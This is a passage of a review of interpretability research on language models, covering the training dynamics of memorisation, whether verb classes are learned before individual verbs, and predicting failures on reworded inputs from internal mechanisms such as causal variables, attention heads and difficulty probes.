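Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked verbatim recall during the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a sequence as memorised if the finished model, given 32 tokens of it, could reproduce the next 32. They compared 32 *recited* sequences, which had more than five copies in the training data, and 32 *recollected* sequences, which had five or fewer, with 32 control sequences that the model hadn't memorised.

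In Pythia-1B, the loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost twice the share it predicted in the controls. Its accuracy on the grammar benchmark BLiMP first levelled off at around the same time. The researchers conclude that memorisation develops alongside basic grammar or before it. This timing doesn't show that the two share weights, since separate mechanisms can develop at the same time.

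The researchers' analysis of training updates is better evidence of sharing. They split the effect of each update on a sequence's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the update and the direction that would increase the model's success on the sequence. The update helps the model learn the sequence if cos θ is positive and makes it forget some of the sequence if cos θ is negative. Updates from a sequence's own occurrences had an average cos θ of 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for controls.

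Updates from other text had a negative cosine for recited sequences, especially in the lower layers. This suggests that the model stores them partly in weights that other text also changes, and so needs repeated exposure to them. For recollected sequences, the cosine was close to zero, which may be why a few exposures were enough. These estimates come from simulated updates at saved points in training and leave out the optimiser's momentum.

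An ablation experiment by Eichin and colleagues seems to support separation instead. Setting at most about 0.002% of Pythia-1B's weights to zero stopped all the recitations and raised the loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1. But the researchers chose those weights for their influence on the same sequences they then tested. The result shows that recitation of these sequences depends on a few weights. It doesn't show whether those weights store memorised text in general, or whether the model's grammar survived.

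Dentan and colleagues disagree that rare memorised sequences are a distinct group. They found no attention pattern specific to them, and suspect that many of these sequences have near-copies in the training data or follow a template. Both findings can be true, because one concerns how a model learns a sequence and the other how it retrieves it. Near-copies could also explain why models can memorise recollected sequences from so few exact copies.

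The studies also locate memorisation in different layers. The curvature edits worked in fairly late MLP blocks, Eichin and colleagues found the strongest learning signals in the lower layers, and Dentan and colleagues associate recall with attention in the final layers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because recitation takes many steps and disrupting any one of them can stop it, wherever the model stores the text.

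### Do models learn classes of verbs before individual verbs?

Knowledge about particular words is harder to separate from general knowledge. "Give" and "sell" both take a recipient after "to", while "go" and "walk" take a place, but each verb also has its own set of words that it typically appears with. Some theories of child language hold that children learn these classes of verbs early, and others that they first store examples and generalise from them later.

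Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested which comes first in GPT-2 small. They took sentences such as "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the" and recorded the model's predictions for the next word at 450 points in training. They averaged the predictions for each verb and measured the distances between verbs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They then looked for two onsets:

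- **Class onset:** verbs are significantly closer to verbs of their own class than to those of the other class.
- **Item onset:** verbs of the same class begin to move apart.

For verbs like "give" and verbs like "go", the class onset came about 50 steps before the item onset. For two smaller classes, verbs like "speak" (with someone) and verbs like "spray" (with something), the onsets coincided. A model that only counted which words occurred with each verb showed the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 is biased towards learning abstractions first.

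A second experiment covered relative clauses and whether verbs take objects. Class-like behaviour again appeared as soon as individual examples began to differ. But the model learned relative clauses at a median of step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give", so even if it learned classes first, it didn't learn relative clauses as one structure for all verbs at once.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner without any abstractions can produce the same order. They simulated two learners that estimate each verb's distribution entirely from that verb's own data, with nothing passing from one verb to another. The first moves smoothly from a uniform guess towards the verb's true distribution:

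estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true distribution

where α rises from 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. In 85% of 5,400 runs, this learner reached the class onset first. In 12% it reached the item onset first, and in 3% the simulation didn't detect both.

The second learner counts observed words and adds a constant k to every count:

estimate for word t = (count of t + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of observations and V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000. A small k makes the learner very sensitive to each new word, and a large k makes it cautious.

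| k | Class onset first | Item onset first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% |

In the remaining runs, the onsets coincided or the simulation missed at least one of them. The learner doesn't acquire abstract classes at any value of k, so the order of the onsets alone can't show that GPT-2 has them.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

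The order depends on k because the two onsets use different kinds of threshold. The class onset uses a relative one, which is met in the simulations when at least 10% of verbs are significantly closer to their own class, however small the distances are. The item onset occurs when the average distance within a class exceeds an absolute threshold of 0.01.

Suppose that early on, the typical distance is 0.002 within a class and 0.003 between classes. The relative test can already detect the difference, but 0.002 is far below the absolute threshold. Later the distances might be 0.012 and 0.018. The ratio is the same, but the item onset occurs only at this point. A learner that moves smoothly away from uniform guesses will therefore usually appear to learn classes first.

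A sensitive learner (k = 0.01) passes the absolute threshold of 0.01 almost immediately. Suppose two verbs have each occurred once, with different words. Each verb's observed word gets a probability of 1.01/11, or about 9%, and every other word gets about 0.09%. The distance between the verbs is then about 0.06, six times the threshold. For a cautious learner (k = 1), the observed word gets about 0.2%, every other word gets about 0.1%, and the distance is only about 0.0002. The cautious learner can therefore learn what the verbs in a class have in common before the differences between individual verbs reach the threshold.

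This explanation may not fully account for Jian and Manning's counting model. They used k = 0.5, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If they smoothed over all of them, kV was about 25,000, far above the 1,000 at which the simulated learner mostly put classes first, yet their model still put individual verbs first. Differences in word frequency might explain this, although Houghton and Kapatsinski found the same general pattern in a simulation with unequal frequencies.

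### Is the distinction well defined?

Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether class knowledge and item knowledge are separate in a neural network. Learning how "give" behaves involves learning what it shares with "sell" and what distinguishes both from "go". Knowledge of the class is therefore embedded in knowledge of each verb, and there may be no clear boundary between the two.

Two kinds of information can be in the same vector and still be separable. Suppose "give" is (2, 1), "sell" is (2, −1) and "go" is (−2, 1), where the first number represents the verb's class and the second a difference between individual verbs. Changing the first number of "give" to −2 would make it behave like a motion verb without altering the second. But being able to describe vectors this way proves little, because any group of vectors can be split into their average and what remains. For the two kinds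 of information to be separate, the model must also use the two parts differently.

One test is whether learning about one verb affects others. Researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 on a single altered sentence with "give", as Rozner and Shain did for other structures, and see whether its predictions for "sell" change more than those for "go". Neither verb's predictions would change in the simulated learners. Houghton and Kapatsinski themselves cite evidence that transformers combine a verb's own data with averages for its class. If so, transformers are not pure memorisers, and the dispute is about whether this pooling counts as abstraction.

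The spread of a change to other verbs can't settle that alone, because a learner that stores examples and generalises from similar ones would also show it. A stricter test would control for similarity by comparing two verbs. The first would belong to the same class as "give" but usually occur in different contexts, and the second would belong to another class but occur in similar contexts to "give". If a change spread mainly to the first verb, class membership would have an effect beyond overall similarity.

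Intervening on hidden states would address the argument more directly. Researchers could use DAS to learn a direction for verb class from some verbs and test it on others, including invented verbs shown to the model in only a few sentences. Swapping the value along this direction should change the expected noun from a recipient to a place for every verb, which would satisfy the requirement of a causal common factor. The swap should also preserve the differences between individual verbs. If researchers could remove those differences without disturbing the class, the distinction between memorised and general knowledge would be meaningful for that model, even though both occupy the same hidden states. If every change to one disrupted the other to a similar extent, Houghton and Kapatsinski's argument would be much stronger.

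## Predicting failures from internal mechanisms

Most of the experiments so far explain failures that have already happened. Several explanations may fit the same failure, because two runs of a model differ in many ways. Prediction is a stricter test because researchers have to commit to an answer before they know the outcome. Ideally, they could predict from the original prompt and the planned change whether the model will fail, without running the reworded prompt. The Cascading Amplification Index can't do this because it needs both runs.

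A wrong prediction can show that an explanation is incomplete. Based only on Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit, someone might have expected agreement errors where an added adverb weakened the circuit's effect, but the model still chose the right verb.

A useful predictor also has to outperform simpler methods. The main alternative is *output confidence*, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which takes almost no computation.

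### Causal variables as predictors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether the parts of a hidden state that cause correct answers on familiar inputs also reveal errors on changed ones. They used five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In PriceTag, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds, which it does by comparing the price with each bound and combining the results. In IOI, it must complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to". Researchers only partly know the mechanisms behind the other three tasks, which are recalling facts (RAVEL), answering exam questions (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP).

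The researchers made ten kinds of change to the inputs, including typos, translated names and rephrased templates, and chose ones that lowered accuracy. The largest drop was from 98% to 71%. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Their first method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether the model computed the variable that the task requires:

1. On familiar prompts that the model gets right, use DAS to find the part of the hidden state that carries the variable, such as "the price is above the lower bound".
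2. Run the changed prompt and save that part.
3. Insert it into k familiar prompts, one at a time.
4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the inserted value should produce.

score = expected answers / k

If 18 out of 20 familiar prompts give the expected answer, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable clearly or that it reached its answer in some other way.

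The second method, *value probing*, avoids the extra runs. A simple classifier predicts the variable's value from the same part of the hidden state, and the score is the probability it assigns to the most likely value. If the classifier assigns 95% to "above" and 5% to "below", the score is 0.95. If it assigns 55% and 45%, the score is 0.55. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

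These are the AUCs for five of the ten changes, with the best of four versions of the confidence score:

| Change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
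| UnlearnHP, rephrased template | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best under eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, and confidence did slightly better on MMLU (0.810 against 0.785). Value probing was much less consistent.

Only two of the ten changes were rephrased templates, and their results are mixed. In the UnlearnHP row, the lead over confidence is smaller than the margin of error. On rephrased IOI prompts, value probing reached 0.805, compared with 0.650 for the best confidence score.

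The ordinary probes are a cleaner test of whether a feature's causal role matters, because only the location changes. Under all six changes to PriceTag, IOI and RAVEL, a correctness probe scored higher at the location of a causal variable than at the last token of the prompt. With translated names, for example, it scored 0.806 instead of 0.607. On the other two tasks the scores hardly differed, probably because the two locations coincide.

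A feature that controls the answer can still be a poor predictor of errors. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that had strong causal effects but were little help in predicting errors, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Both methods also use activations from the changed prompt, and counterfactual simulation requires the model's answer to it. They can flag an answer as doubtful before anyone has checked it, but they can't predict which rewording will cause a failure before the model is run on it.

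Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested the two methods on code in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They asked a model whether a program solved a given problem, then predicted whether its yes-or-no verdict was right. When they trained on one programming language and tested on another, value probing beat confidence by 0.09 AUC for Qwen3-Coder-30B, and beat the best method without causal features by 0.04 on average. But no method was clearly best for gpt-oss-20b, and no predictor of verdicts transferred reliably between two sets of programming problems. The gain for Qwen3-Coder came from the part of the hidden state that DAS had found, not from the swaps themselves. So the advantage of causal features carries over to code, but it is smaller and depends on the model.

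### Attention patterns that predict a rule

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came closer to prediction in the strict sense, because they examined only how models processed familiar inputs. They trained 270 very small models to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- **Equal count:** the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
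- **Nesting:** in addition, no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

The test strings, such as ")(", had equal counts but bad nesting, so only a model that followed the nesting rule would reject them.

The researchers looked for signs of the nesting rule in attention heads. Reading "())(" from the left and subtracting the closing from the opening parentheses gives running totals of 1, 0, −1 and 0. The negative total at the third symbol marks a violation. In some models, a head's attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

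Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head. On models set aside for testing, the heads had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the number of layers and other training settings. When a model's combination of settings was new, the heads predicted better than the settings, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.54.

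A second experiment, closer to the agreement example, used English questions. To turn "The cat does chase the birds that do sing" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since both rules select "does". The rules select different words in "The cat that doesn't sleep does chase the birds", much as a first-noun cue can select a noun other than the grammatical subject. Of the 59 models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar ones. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the 20 models without such a head also mostly followed that rule, so the head's presence is informative but far from decisive.

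These attention patterns often didn't cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues made the heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Among the parenthesis models, those with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less, as expected. But models with the other, more common type followed the rule more, so those heads had been reducing how often the models followed it. In the question models, the change had almost no effect.

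Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour is worthwhile even without a causal explanation. That seems right for a warning system, but prediction alone isn't enough to guide repairs, because strengthening the more common type of head to encourage nesting would probably have made the model worse.

Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even where it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. An ablation on the original prompt could therefore miss a component that matters for the reworded prompt. Eighteen single-layer models judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. These models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, where that cue would have given many wrong answers. So a surface cue can have no visible effect until the input changes.

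Li and colleagues' results do not necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features predict best. Huang and colleagues compare inputs to one model, while Li and colleagues compare models and can use any trace that tends to correlate with a rule. Learning such a correlation requires many similar models with known behaviour, which researchers seldom have for a large commercial model.

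### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest for interpretability methods as a companion to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which AI systems solve new mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must decide whether the model would still solve it after such changes. Their programs can use the model's weights and activations as well as its output.

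The organisers planned 180 problems, 150 for training and 30 for a hidden test, half of them never published before. With at least eight models, that would give about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Each problem has a symbolic version, in which a short program computes the answer from the problem's inputs. For example, the organisers can change the side lengths in a geometry problem and recalculate the answer. Other changes include new names, typos, irrelevant information and a different setting for the same mathematics.

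The proposal gives examples of large drops in accuracy:

| Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrasing | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typos | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edits that keep the answer | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Different setting | 60% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | Made unsolvable | 100% | 10% |

Each row is a single problem that the organisers picked as an example, so the table doesn't show how common such drops are. All the figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from six correct answers to three, which could easily be chance. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

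The organisers tested two baselines on a sample of the data with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, using cross-validation (repeatedly training on one part and testing on the rest). A classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right in 69.23% of cases (±10.13 points). A probe on the last input token was right in 58.37% (±7.5 points), barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the probe's small lead came from reporting the best layer. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) found that the average over all layers was 50.1%, and that choosing the layer without looking at the test cases gave 55.2%.

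No final results from the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* were available by 5 December 2026, although the proposal had scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December. The challenge's website lists the workshop for 11 December.

### An entry that predicts difficulty

Ishraq and colleagues' own program did fairly well without finding any mechanism of failure. They noticed that in all 20 pairs where the organisers had labelled two of the four small models on the same problem, the labels agreed. Robustness therefore seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model.

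So they predicted difficulty instead, measured by how many tokens Qwen3.5-4B wrote when solving each of 497 olympiad problems. They trained linear probes, without using robustness labels, to predict the logarithm of that number from each small model's hidden states while it read the problem. If the predicted difficulty was below a threshold, they classified the model's success as robust.

| Method | Hidden cases, small models | Hidden cases, main track | Published cases, small models |
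|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every problem, set per model | 9 of 14 | 12 of 21 | 18 of 34 |
| Length of the problem | – | 12 of 21 | 24 of 34 |
| Difficulty probe | 10 of 14 | 14 of 21 | 28 of 34 |

The probe leads by only one or two answers on the hidden cases, and Ishraq and colleagues had used earlier leaderboard scores to help set the thresholds. The published cases are not an independent test either, because the idea that easier problems are more robust came from those cases. It is also unclear whether hidden states are needed. A predictor based on word counts ranked the published cases almost as well, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.88, though it was worse at predicting the length of reasoning on other problems.

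On another dataset, MATH, the relationship reversed, and the probe's AUC fell to 0.35. One type of change, moving a problem to a different setting, determined most of the labels there. This change was applied to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest, which may be why easy problems looked fragile. A predictor's performance can therefore depend on how the labels were built.

The olympiad labels have a similar problem. A case counts as fragile if any type of change lowers accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. In a sample of seven problems, an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem most often decided the label, and surface changes rarely did. The right response to a contradictory problem is that no solution exists, so a model that repeats its old answer hasn't produced a flip in the sense used here. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B didn't point out the contradiction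 in any of 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them. An entry could do well mainly by predicting whether a model checks a problem's premises.

### Separating difficulty and familiarity from the cause

A program can accurately predict failures after rewording from a problem's difficulty alone. Suppose a model fails after rewording on 20% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A program that predicts failure on every hard problem and success on every easy one is right 80% of the time. But it makes the same prediction for every rewording of a problem, so it can't identify which wording causes the failure.

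Campos and colleagues found this pattern when they predicted whether programs were correct. Their predictors transferred between sets of problems largely by identifying the problems that the model tended to fail. The predictors were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem.

Familiarity is another possible confounder. Ishraq and colleagues measured it by the probability that a model assigned to the text of a problem. Qwen3.5-4B detected added contradictions in 23% of attempts on the most familiar fifth of problems and 39% on the least familiar fifth. Models may process familiar problems less carefully, but the correlation was weak, and it was no longer clearly above zero among problems of similar length.

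Difficulty might also be part of the cause, since a model that can barely solve a problem may be easier to disturb. To test this, Ishraq and colleagues shifted Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states along the probe's direction. This changed the probe's reading but not the length of the model's reasoning. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a larger shift might still have an effect.

A better test for flips would use two rewordings of one question, where the model gets one right and the other wrong. The predictor would have to pick the failure before the model runs on either version, so guessing would score 50%. This would hold the question's difficulty constant, and researchers could match the two wordings for familiarity. If a predictor passed by using a signal such as a weak representation of "plural subject", the next step would be to strengthen that signal in the failing version and weaken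 it in the other. Li and colleagues' more common type of head predicted the nesting rule well but would fail this step.
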